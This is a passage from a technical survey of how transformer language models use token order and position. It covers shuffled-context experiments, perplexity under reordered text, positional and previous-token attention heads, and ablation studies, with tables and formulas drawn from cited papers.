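Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tested the nearest tokens instead. They gave GPT-2 Small 50 tokens of context but treated the order of the last n as unknown. Let C be the earlier context, B the unordered tokens and π one possible order. They compared two ways of predicting the next token w:

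$$p_{\text{random}}(w)=\frac1{n!}\sum_{\pi}p(w\mid C,\pi),\qquad p_{\text{inferred}}(w)=\sum_{\pi}p(\pi\mid C,B)\,p(w\mid C,\pi).$$

The first averages the model's predictions over all orders equally. The second gives more weight to the orders that GPT-2 itself considers likely.

| Unordered tokens | Accuracy, order inferred | Accuracy, random orders | Perplexity, order inferred | Perplexity, random orders | True order ranked likeliest |
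|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.1% | 38.1% | 30.1 | 30.1 | 100% |
| 2 | 38.1% | 31.3% | 30.5 | 49.4 | 98.5% |
| 4 | 37.3% | 21.8% | 32.2 | 97.0 | 94.0% |
| 7 | 36.3% | 14.3% | 35.1 | 177.1 | 83.0% |

Inferring the order of seven unordered tokens lowers accuracy by about two percentage points and raises loss by 0.15 nats, compared with 24 points and 1.77 nats for random orders.

Both rows of predictions use the same model, tokens and 5,040 orders, but weight the orders differently. GPT-2 ranks the true order first 83% of the time, so the inferred prediction is mostly the one it would make from normal text. With equal weights, the true order contributes only 1/5,040 of the average, and the true previous token comes last in only one in seven orders.

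Whitammer and colleagues give the example "Our Father, who art in Heaven, hallowed be thy", where the next word should be "name". GPT-2 splits "hallowed" into two tokens. If the last four tokens are in random order, the first piece of "hallowed" comes last a quarter of the time. When it does, it strongly suggests that the second piece comes next, and this makes the second piece the most likely prediction overall. When GPT-2 infers the order, it still predicts "name".

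GPT-2 is sensitive to order despite the small loss of accuracy. A model that ignored order would assign all 5,040 orders the same probability, and the two averages would be identical. GPT-2 can recover the order because of this sensitivity and because a handful of English words usually fits together in only one likely way. The test texts came from a re-creation of GPT-2's training data, which may have made the order easier to recover.

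Trying every order is impossible for longer texts, since even 20 tokens have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. For whole sentences, Whitammer and colleagues used a search that repeatedly cuts a sentence into pieces, rearranges them and keeps the new order if GPT-2 finds it more likely. They then gave the reordered sentences to BERT models they had fine-tuned on normal sentences. On a sentiment test, accuracy was 91.9% with the original order, 80.7% with random order and 86.0% with the order the search found. The search can change a sentence's meaning, as when it turned "The mouse chases the cat" into "The cat chases the mouse".

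### Shuffled reasoning in newer models

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models from 2025: OLMo-3.1-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model wrote out its reasoning on a problem. Chen and colleagues then reordered the reasoning, gave it back to the same model and asked for an immediate answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on competition mathematics and programming problems.

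| Reasoning supplied | OLMo, math | GPT-OSS, math | DeepSeek, math | OLMo, code | GPT-OSS, code | DeepSeek, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 55.9 | 50.3 | 63.5 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 | 46.3 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| Words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 | 0.3 | 31.1 | 27.2 |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 20.8 |
| None | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 21.8 | 0.0 |

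On math, OLMo and DeepSeek did as well with shuffled words as with the original text. The task was mostly to find an answer already in the reasoning. Masking the answer wherever it appeared lowered GPT-OSS's score from 91.3% to 73.3%, and masking every digit lowered it to zero. Attention heads that match content could find a number without knowing the order of the words around it.

Code depends much more on order. Shuffling lines lowered OLMo's accuracy on code by almost ten percentage points, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it lowers accuracy by less than half a point in every domain. Scrambling the words within each line lowered OLMo's code accuracy from 56% to 4%, while DeepSeek's stayed at about 65%.

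Of the two kinds of shuffling, only token shuffling separates the pieces of a word. The large gap between the two on math therefore suggests that these models depend heavily on adjacent word pieces. Either previous-token heads or subword joiners could explain this dependence.

### Training a model to use shuffled context

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, avoided the problem of unfamiliar input by training a separate model for each kind of altered context. Their models had the GPT-2 architecture and learned from Wikipedia. Each one read 512 altered tokens and then predicted up to 512 normal ones. The share of useful information that an alteration removes is

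$$A=\frac{L_{\text{altered}}-L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{full}}},$$

where L_full is the loss with the extra 512 tokens intact and L_none is the loss without them. If A is 0, the alteration does no harm. If it is 1, the model might as well not have the extra text.

| Change to the earlier text | Information lost, next 256 tokens | Information lost, following 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
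| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Substitute older text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

The 84% loss is a share of a small amount, since lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. A test that measures the total change in the model's loss could easily miss part of that improvement, so the 84% figure does not necessarily contradict the finding that order stops mattering after 50 tokens.

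The second and third rows are also relevant to previous-token heads. Shuffling groups of three keeps about two-thirds of neighboring pairs intact. Shuffling within each group keeps only about a quarter of them in their original order, but every word stays within two places of where it was. Shuffling within groups does less damage even though it breaks more pairs, so these models seem to rely more on approximate position than on exact pairs in distant text.

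### Why every fixed order has the same ideal perplexity

Reversed text is not inherently harder to predict. Let σ be any fixed order of the n positions in a text. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}P\big(x_{\sigma(i)}\mid x_{\sigma(1)},\ldots,x_{\sigma(i-1)}\big)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P\big(x_{\sigma(1)},\ldots,x_{\sigma(i)}\big)}{P\big(x_{\sigma(1)},\ldots,x_{\sigma(i-1)}\big)}=P(x_1,\ldots,x_n).$$

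Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves the joint probability of all n tokens at their original positions. Perplexity is this probability raised to the power −1/n, so it is the same for every σ, including the normal and reversed orders.

Suppose a text has two tokens, "Ada Lovelace". If "Ada" comes first with probability 0.02 and "Lovelace" follows it with probability 0.3, the text has probability 0.006. In reverse, "Lovelace" might come first with probability 0.0075 and "Ada" might follow it with probability 0.8, which also gives 0.006. The perplexity is 12.9 in both orders, but reversal makes the first token harder to predict and the second easier.

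On average, knowing either token in a neighboring pair also reduces uncertainty about the other by the same amount. A previous-token head could therefore be just as useful to a model trained on reversed text.

The result does not hold if every text gets a new random order. The ideal loss per token then rises by

$$\frac{\ln n!-H(\Pi\mid\text{shuffled text})}{n},$$

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the order Π once all the shuffled tokens are known. The penalty is largest when the tokens fully reveal their original order. For seven tokens it can reach 1.22 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by 3.4.

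### What trained models do

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, proved the chain-rule result for language models and tested it with 27 GPT-2 models. The models combined three sizes, three token orders (normal, reversed and one fixed permutation) and three random starting points, and all were trained on the same 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers. Luo and Love (2025), in *Backwards Compatible*, describe the permuted text as randomly shuffled, but every sequence used the same permutation, as the theorem requires.

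The table gives the average perplexity gap between orders, divided by the gap's standard deviation across texts. This ratio measures how consistent the gap is, not how large it is in perplexity. The forward models did better in every comparison.

| Parameters | Forward and reversed | Forward and permuted |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 0.19 | 2.38 |
| 355 million | 0.42 | 2.06 |
| 774 million | 0.67 | 2.15 |

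Reversed models had perplexities close to those of forward models, with a correlation above 0.99 across texts. Permuted models did much worse. The ideal perplexity is the same in each case, so the gaps must come from what the models learned.

The distance between original neighbors is a likely explanation. After reversal, a token's original neighbors are still one place away, so a head with a fixed offset can attend to one of them. After a random permutation of 1,023 positions, two tokens that end up side by side were originally about 341 places apart on average. To attend to an original neighbor, a head would need a different offset at almost every position. GPT-2's learned position embeddings might allow that, but the model would have to learn hundreds of separate pairings.

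Luo and colleagues also measured how attention varied with distance. They ranked each token's attention weights on all the tokens available to it, then averaged the ranks over the heads in each layer. In the forward and reversed models, the nearest and farthest tokens ranked highest. The high ranks of the farthest tokens fit the strong attention that many heads give to the start of a text. In the permuted model, ranks generally fell with distance in most layers, and attention was much more spread out, especially in the early and middle layers.

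These averages cannot show which heads are responsible. If one head in a layer puts 0.85 of its attention on the previous token and the other eleven each put 0.01 there, the average is 0.08, the same as if all twelve heads put 0.08 there. Ranks discard even more information because, like the 90% rule, they ignore the size of the weights.

### Faults in earlier comparisons

According to Luo and colleagues, several earlier studies did not compare the same probabilities in both directions. Some left out a start token, so their models never predicted the first token of each sequence. In the "Ada Lovelace" example, the forward model would then be scored only on the 0.3 and the reversed model only on the 0.8, so the reversed text would look much easier to predict.

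Other researchers retrained the tokenizer on reversed characters, which produces different tokens. *PTP* (2026) trains models on reversed text to reconstruct a prompt from its response. It keeps the original tokens by tokenizing the text before reversing the token order.

Yu and colleagues found that more than half of their texts were easier to predict in reverse. Reversed text was harder at first but became easier as context accumulated, while the difficulty of normal text stayed about the same. The chain rule allows difficulty to differ between positions, but the total for a complete text should be the same in both directions. Yu and colleagues left out the first and last tokens, so their totals could differ even for a perfect model.

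Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, also left out the start token, but they tested a wider range of orders. They trained GPT-2 Small models on English sentences that they had reordered after splitting them into tokens. From highest to lowest, the main perplexities were:

1. a new random order for each sentence;
2. one fixed order for each sentence length;
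3. a fixed order within windows of ten, five or three tokens, with smaller windows doing better;
4. normal English.

Putting every other token first and the rest after them gave a perplexity close to that of the three-token windows. Reversed sentences were much closer to their normal control than most shuffled ones were to theirs.

Of the first two orders, only the new random order raises even a perfect model's perplexity, because such a model could undo an order that is fixed for each length. The models learned something about these fixed orders, since each had a lower perplexity on its own order than on the others. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 favors languages in which tokens that predict each other are close together. Their results were similar without position encoding, so the preference does not depend on GPT-2's position embeddings.

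Models sometimes learn more easily from text that is not in its normal order. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) cites work in which small transformers learned addition better when they wrote the answer in reverse. Starting with the last digit lets a model work out each carry before writing the digit that depends on it, as people do on paper.

### The word-piece leak

A separate dispute concerns models trained on shuffled sentences. In 2021, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words within sentences and trained versions of RoBERTa on the result. RoBERTa is a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. After fine-tuning on normal text, these versions did almost as well as the original on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Their scores dropped by about 3 points on average, compared with about 19 for a model without position embeddings. The small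 drop seemed to suggest that word order mattered little, but it did not explain why position embeddings still helped so much.

*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* found that the shuffled-text models had still learned about word order. A simple classifier used two words' vectors from a normal sentence to predict which word came first. It was right 80% of the time with the original model, 72% with the shuffled-text model and 50% (chance) with the model without position embeddings.

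Much of this knowledge leaked in because Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the words before splitting them into tokens, so "sap" and "iens" stayed adjacent and in order wherever "sapiens" ended up. Heads that attend to neighboring tokens were therefore still useful, and the model's attention did favor neighbors, even in the first layer.

Shuffling after the split removes this cue but leaves weaker ones. Short sentences keep some of their original pairs by chance. Sentence length is another cue, because some words are more common in short sentences. To check this, the researchers generated text by drawing words at random. The position embeddings showed no structure when all the words came from one distribution, but showed some when short and long sentences had different distributions.

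The gap between the original model and the shuffled-text model also depends on the test. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%. In a similar example, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", swapping the two names changes who "he" is. The score fell from 73.5 to 61.1 on ReCoRD, a reading test, but by only about 2 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect. Sinha and colleagues were right that many tests require little knowledge of word order, but a model that scores well on them may still have learned some.

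### From loss to heads

Whole-model loss can show how far back token order affects predictions and how well a model learns a new order, but it cannot identify a previous-token head. The LSTM that Khandelwal and colleagues tested was very sensitive to the order of the last 20 tokens, although it had no attention heads. In a transformer, any of the kinds of head described earlier could produce the same rise in loss when tokens are reordered.

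Previous-token heads can contribute to a rise in loss even when the nearest token stays in place. Suppose a researcher shuffles the tokens from 2 to 20 places back and the loss rises. A previous-token head at the last position still attends to the same token, but that token has a new predecessor, so a chain of previous-token heads can carry different information to the last position.

An unchanged loss is equally hard to interpret. Reversing text more than 50 tokens back should, by definition, make previous-token heads at those positions attend to different tokens. But if the model makes little use of the information from those heads at the end of the text, its loss there will barely change.

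A model trained on reversed text develops its own heads. In that model, a head that looks one token back reads the token that came next in the original text. The success of such a head shows that a head at offset 1 can be useful in either direction, but not which heads a model trained on normal text uses.

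## Position counted in words, items or characters

Most of the distances described so far are counted in tokens. Models can also track position in words, names or characters, such as which word is third in a sentence, which name is second or which character is 40th in a line. A head can be positional in one of these units without having a fixed offset in tokens. Suppose a head attends from the first token of each word to the first token of the previous word. The offset is 1 if the previous word is "help", which is a single token in GPT-2, and 3 if it is "alpaca", which GPT-2 splits into "al", "p" and "aca".

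### Word position in GPT-2 Small

In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Neel Nanda tested whether GPT-2 Small keeps track of word position. Each prompt had the same 19-token opening, followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. Nanda trained a probe on the residual stream after layer 3, at the last token of each word, to predict the word's position among the seven. The validation prompts used words absent from the training prompts.

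The probe could often distinguish words that ended at the same token position. With Nanda's mix of word lengths, for example, the fourth token after the opening ends the second word 73% of the time, the third 24% and the fourth 3%. A probe that used only token position would always predict the second word there. Nanda's probe was usually correct for the first few words but much less accurate on later ones. Nanda did not record its overall accuracy.

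A simpler cue, whether the token begins with a space, could explain part of this result. GPT-2's tokens include the space before a word, so a word whose last token begins with a space is only one token long. At a given position, a one-token word leaves room for more words before it. At that fourth token, the word has a 38% chance of being the third word if the token begins with a space and a 14% chance if it does not.

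A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test for use, one could remove the directions the probe reads and check whether any head's attention changes. Nanda suggested this experiment but did not run it.

Nanda also guessed how a head might count words. It could give a score of 3 to the last full stop or line break, a score of 1 to each token that begins with a space, and almost no attention to anything else. After n one-point tokens, their total share of the attention would be

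$$\frac{n\,e}{e^{3}+n\,e}=\frac{n}{n+e^{2}} .$$

This rises from 12% after one word to 21% after two, but only from 45% after six to 49% after seven. The increase per word shrinks as the count grows, which would explain why later words are harder to tell apart.

### The order of two names

The best-known position signal of this kind is in GPT-2 Small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such prompts, and traced most of this behavior to 26 heads.

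At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token after it. The induction heads rely on two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Four later heads, the S-inhibition heads, move this information to the end of the prompt, where they make the name-copying heads attend less to "John", which leaves "Mary" as the answer.

The S-inhibition heads carry a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, and a position signal, which indicates where that name first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. Reversing the three tokens "Mary and John" gives "John and Mary", which inverts the position signal but leaves "John" as the repeated name. Using other names in the same places removes the token signal. Making "Mary" the repeated name inverts both signals.

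The table gives the average logit difference, which is the log of how many times likelier "Mary" is than "John".

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

These values are close to 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is inverted, and T is 1, 0 or −1 if the token signal is original, absent or inverted. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. Inverting only the position signal makes the model prefer "John".

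The position signal does not encode absolute token position. Substituting outputs from prompts with a longer opening left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57 compared with 3.56. Wang and colleagues suspected that the signal was mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John".

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reported that this was also wrong. They broke the attention output of layer 5 into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Three features mattered for the task, and they appeared to record whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

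To check, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts. When those prompts had different names and extra text both at the start and between the two mentions, the model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting the outputs to zero. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it kept just 43%. A signal meaning "second name in the sentence" should have survived that change. Nanda, who had cited this circuit as a reason to think that models count names, is an author of the study that found otherwise.

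Previous-token and induction heads could signal which of two names came first without counting, by using the word next to a name. When "John" appears a second time, an induction head there attends to the token that followed the first "John". That token is "and" in "John and Mary" and "went" in "Mary and John went".

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts that mention "Mary" again before the second "John". One extra mention lowered the logit difference from 3.48 to 2.12, and two lowered it to 1.23, but the model still used all 26 heads. At the token after each name, previous-token head 4.11 attended to both names about equally, while the other previous-token head, 2.2, attended much more to whichever name came first. In prompts like these, "and" follows the first name, so head 2.2 may be responding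 to that word rather than to the order. Either way, its attention to the previous token depends on more than the offset.

### Retrieving one item of a pair

With longer lists, models rely less on position. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied prompts that pair items, like the name-and-color lists used for the permutation scores. When a prompt pairs names with foods, they distinguished three ways to answer a question such as "What does Ann love?" A positional mechanism finds the position of Ann's pair in the list, such as second, and retrieves the answer from that position. A lexical mechanism looks up "Ann" and retrieves the food paired with her. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself.

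The model needs the pointer because of the causal mask. If the prompt includes "Tim loves tea" and the question is "Who loves tea?", the vector at "Tim" cannot contain information about "tea", which comes later. The model can instead copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea", then find it there when answering the question and follow it back to "Tim".

To separate the three mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on two prompts and copied the last token's residual stream from the second run into the first. They did this at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer.

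| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

If the copied vector means "second pair", the model should now answer the first prompt with "jam". If it means "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it is a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the copy has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

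In Gemma-2-2b-it with 20 groups of items, position alone determined the answer near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many other answers came from groups close to the right position, so the position signal there was imprecise. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when it came first.

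They then modeled the score of group i as a sum of three terms:

$$Y_i=w_P\,\mathcal N(i;\,p,\sigma_p^2)+w_L(\ell)\,\mathbf 1[i=\ell]+w_R(r)\,\mathbf 1[i=r].$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select groups p, ℓ and r, respectively. The first term is a bell curve around p whose width σ depends on p, while the other two each raise the score of a single group. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A rule that always chose group p scored 0.44, slightly below the 0.50 for giving every group equal probability. Removing the positional term from the formula lowered its score to 0.67, so position still matters a lot.

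The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and in two of those models on all ten tasks. Position became less reliable in the middle of the list as the number of groups grew. Padding shorter lists with filler to the length of a 20-group prompt changed little, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of tokens. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal nearly disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

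These interventions show that a model can use an item's place in a list and its content at the same time, but not which heads carry the position signal, because they replace the whole residual stream at one token.

### Characters since the last line break

A model must count characters to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To decide whether the next word fits, it needs the length of the current line, the usual line width and the length of the word. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this on text wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted line breaks in the right places.

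Several heads in the first layer estimate the character count together. Each attends to the last newline token for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Suppose a head attends only to the newline for the first four tokens and has stopped attending to it after 12. Tokens average about four characters, so the head's output indicates about 16 characters when it attends only to the newline and about 48 when it has stopped. The head then adjusts this estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

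One head gives only a rough estimate of the count, but others shift their attention away from the newline at different points. Five first-layer heads together explain 93% of the variation in the true count, and 11 heads in the first two layers explain 97%.

Later "boundary heads" compare the count with the width of an earlier line. They use the same principle as the circular position vectors described above, but count positions in characters. Each head's query and key matrices shift one set of vectors so that a count matches a slightly larger line width, so the head attends strongly to the newline when the current line is nearly full. The shift differs between heads, so together they indicate how many characters remain.

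Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the count. Removing the six directions that represent it raised the loss substantially only when the next token was a newline, and substituting the average values for a different count changed where the model broke the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports a similar result in a small model trained to break lines. Removing the count had no effect early in training but harmed performance more as the representation formed.

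Finding the newline still depends on content. When the researchers inserted "@@" into a line, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attended to "@@", which disrupted the prediction of the next line break. In files that record code changes, "@@" marks a place where a line count might need to restart.

Other models differ in how well they track characters. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used probes to predict the number of characters since the last newline. The best probe explained 87% of the variation in Gemma-2-9B but only 36% in GPT-2. Pythia-410m predicted 64% of line breaks correctly, while the GPT-2 models, including the larger GPT-2-XL, predicted only 12% to 20%. GPT-2 is therefore a poor choice for studying character-counting heads. The probe results are correlational, so they don't show that the models use this information.

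A head that measures line width can have other functions. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one in the same Claude model across a wide range of text. It attends from a newline to an earlier newline, as expected. It also attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", which the model splits into those two tokens, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviors.

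On years and split words, this head looks like a previous-token head, but it attends one token back only when particular tokens are present. Among years, it does so strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986. Random tokens would rarely trigger this behavior, and the head's average offset profile would mix offsets of one token with offsets of a whole line.

### Choosing what to reverse

For heads like these, the result of a reversal depends on the unit. Suppose a fixed opening is followed by "sick alpaca, red apple and", with "alpaca" split into three tokens and the final "and" as the query. The table shows which token each of four hypothetical heads should attend to after each of three reversals of the text before "and". The character count includes spaces.

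| | Original | Tokens reversed | Words reversed | Items reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text before "and" | sick al·p·aca, red apple | apple red, aca p al sick | apple red, al·p·aca sick | red apple, sick al·p·aca |
| Previous token | apple | sick | sick | aca |
| Last token of the second word back | red | al | aca | sick |
| First token of the second item | red | aca | al | sick |
| Token nine characters back | red | p | p | sick |

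In the original text, the last three heads all attend to "red". Reversing the words separates the heads and keeps "alpaca" intact. Reversing the tokens also separates them, but it breaks "alpaca" into pieces, so the second word back is only "al". Reversing the items does not separate them here, though items with different numbers of words would at least distinguish the word-counting head from the item-counting one.

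The unit reversed should match the kind of position being tested. To test for a fixed token offset, the experimenter should reverse tokens, using single-token words as before. To test whether a head counts words, it is better to reverse whole words of varying lengths and add up the attention on each word's tokens. The formula m + 1 − d then applies with m and d counted in words. To test whether a head counts items, the experimenter should reverse whole items but keep commas, newlines and words such as "and" in place, because the head may use them as landmarks.

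Reversal is a weak test for character counting. Reversing the words within a line doesn't change the line's length, so the character count at the newline should stay about the same. A better test is to replace words with longer or shorter ones that have the same number of tokens. A character-counting head should then respond differently, while a head with a fixed token offset should keep attending to the same position.

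## What removing positional heads does

An attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, but the head's effect also depends on what it copies from them and whether later layers use it. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the previous token may write only a tiny vector, repeat what another head writes, or add information that later layers don't use. To find out whether a head matters, researchers disable all or part of it (ablation) and measure how much worse the model does.

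### Ways to disable a head

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses the head's output on another text chosen at random. Projecting out a subspace removes only part of the output h. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new output is

$$h'=h-UU^{\top}h .$$

The head then works as before, except that it cannot write anything along those directions.

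The measured effect of removing a head can depend on the ablation method. A head that always attends to the start token writes the same vector at every position, so mean ablation replaces that vector with itself and has no effect. Zero ablation removes the vector, which later layers may depend on, so the loss can rise even though the head carries no information about the text.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from ablation into deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts a value that makes later layers treat the input as a different text or that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that raises the loss least. In GPT-2 Small, on a task of choosing between two names, this did 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation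 for the median component. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports the related problem that circuits found with zero ablation needed more components to perform well.

For projection, the usual control is to remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. But a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space holds on average only k/d of a vector's squared length. With three dimensions out of 4,096, that is 0.07%, while the subspace under test may hold far more. The control rules out that projecting out any subspace of that size causes the damage, but it does not show that the meaning assigned to the tested subspace is correct.

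### Fixed attention in translation models

Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, trained translation models in which seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer had attention patterns that never changed. Three of these heads put all their attention on the current, previous or next token. The other four spread it over the text to the left, the text to the right, or the whole sentence with more weight near one end. With six encoder and six decoder layers, the model scored 24.63 BLEU on English to German, compared with 25.02 for ordinary attention. With only 133,000 training sentences, fixed patterns raised the score for Vietnamese to English from 26.15 to 29.16.

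They then disabled one pattern at a time, in all six encoder layers of the trained model. The table gives the change in BLEU.

| Pattern removed | English–German | German–English | English–Vietnamese | Vietnamese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | +0.12 | −0.04 | +0.16 | −0.05 |
| Previous token | −3.05 | −3.26 | −2.71 | −3.04 |
| Next token | −2.08 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −2.15 |
| Wider left context | −1.42 | −2.85 | −2.82 | −3.09 |
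| Learned head | −0.58 | −0.78 | −0.18 | +0.36 |

Removing current-token heads has almost no effect, even though their attention patterns are as sharp as those of previous-token heads. The residual stream already holds the current token, so a head that copies it adds little.

The wider left context pattern excludes the current and previous tokens and gives more attention to the closer of the remaining tokens. With ten tokens in range, the token two back gets 33% of the attention and the one three back gets 24%. In the Vietnamese models, removing this pattern did slightly more damage than removing the previous-token pattern, so a broad distance-based head can matter as much as a previous-token head.

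*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) also replaced the decoder's learned attention to its own earlier output with fixed patterns. Each head's attention followed a narrow bell curve centered on the previous, current or next token. On the two largest datasets, BLEU fell from 26.8 to 26.3 and from 40.3 to 39.1. The models still needed some attention between tokens, since the English to Romanian score was 33.0 with ordinary attention, 32.9 with the fixed curves and 27.0 with no self-attention. Fixing the decoder's attention to the source sentence as well lowered BLEU by about 5 to 10 points across the datasets.

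These results do not show that a large language model could work without learned attention. You et al. trained their models with the fixed patterns from the start, so the other parts could adapt, and their tests suggest that the feed-forward layers did. The pruning by Voita et al. also involved further training. A decoder-only language model also has no separate attention to a source sentence, so its self-attention has to retrieve information from anywhere in the prompt. No fixed pattern can replace an induction head, because where an induction head attends depends on the tokens.

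Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, ran a more relevant test on decoder models. In Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters, they replaced attention with its average for each pair of token types, such as how much "was" attends to "October". Early in training, this left the loss unchanged. Around the time induction heads formed, it began to raise the loss, and the increase grew as training continued. The averages depend on token types rather than positions, but the results show that fixed attention rules can no longer match the model's loss once it learns to use its context.

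### Removing previous-token heads from Llama

The clearest removal experiment on a large language model is in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026), which used a task Park and colleagues introduced in 2025. Sixteen words, each a single token, occupy the squares of a four-by-four grid. A random walk moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, and the prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B contains only the list of 1,400 words the walk visits. The model's accuracy at each step is the total probability it assigns to the current word's neighbors. Accuracy reaches about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words, compared with about 0.20 if the probability were spread evenly over the 16 words.

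An induction circuit can do this without representing a grid. If "bird" once followed "apple", the two must be neighbors, so "bird" is a valid prediction whenever "apple" appears again.

To find the heads involved, Arditi ran the model on sequences of 32 random tokens repeated once and ranked all 1,024 heads by previous-token score and by induction score. Arditi then zero-ablated between 1 and 32 heads from the top of each list. The controls were sets of 32 random heads from outside the top 32 of both lists.

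| Heads removed | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Removing two previous-token heads did at least as much damage as removing four induction heads. Without the top induction heads, accuracy was lower but kept rising as the walk went on, whereas it leveled off without the top previous-token heads. A likely reason is that the previous-token heads supply keys to many induction heads. When some induction heads are missing, the others can still use the growing number of earlier matches, but extra matches help little without the keys that identify them.

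Like the lag test, the induction ranking cannot distinguish heads that match tokens from heads that attend at a fixed distance. The token after the earlier match was always 31 tokens back, so a head that always attends 31 tokens back would score as highly as a true induction head.

### The map of the grid

Park and colleagues found that the model's vectors for the 16 words come to resemble the grid. Arditi reproduced this at layer 26 by averaging each word's vectors over the last 200 positions and plotting the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. Words that were neighbors on the grid lay near each other in the plot. Park and colleagues thought this map lets the model predict valid steps.

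Removing the top 32 induction heads left the map intact but lowered accuracy to about 0.40, so the map alone is not enough for accurate predictions. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads disrupted the map, so those heads help to produce it.

Arditi's explanation is neighbor mixing. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to the current one, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbor. Averaged over many visits, the vector for word i becomes roughly

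$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j ,$$

where eᵢ is the word's original vector and N(i) is the set of its neighbors. Arditi applied this formula once to 16 random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, and the same kind of plot then showed a clear grid.

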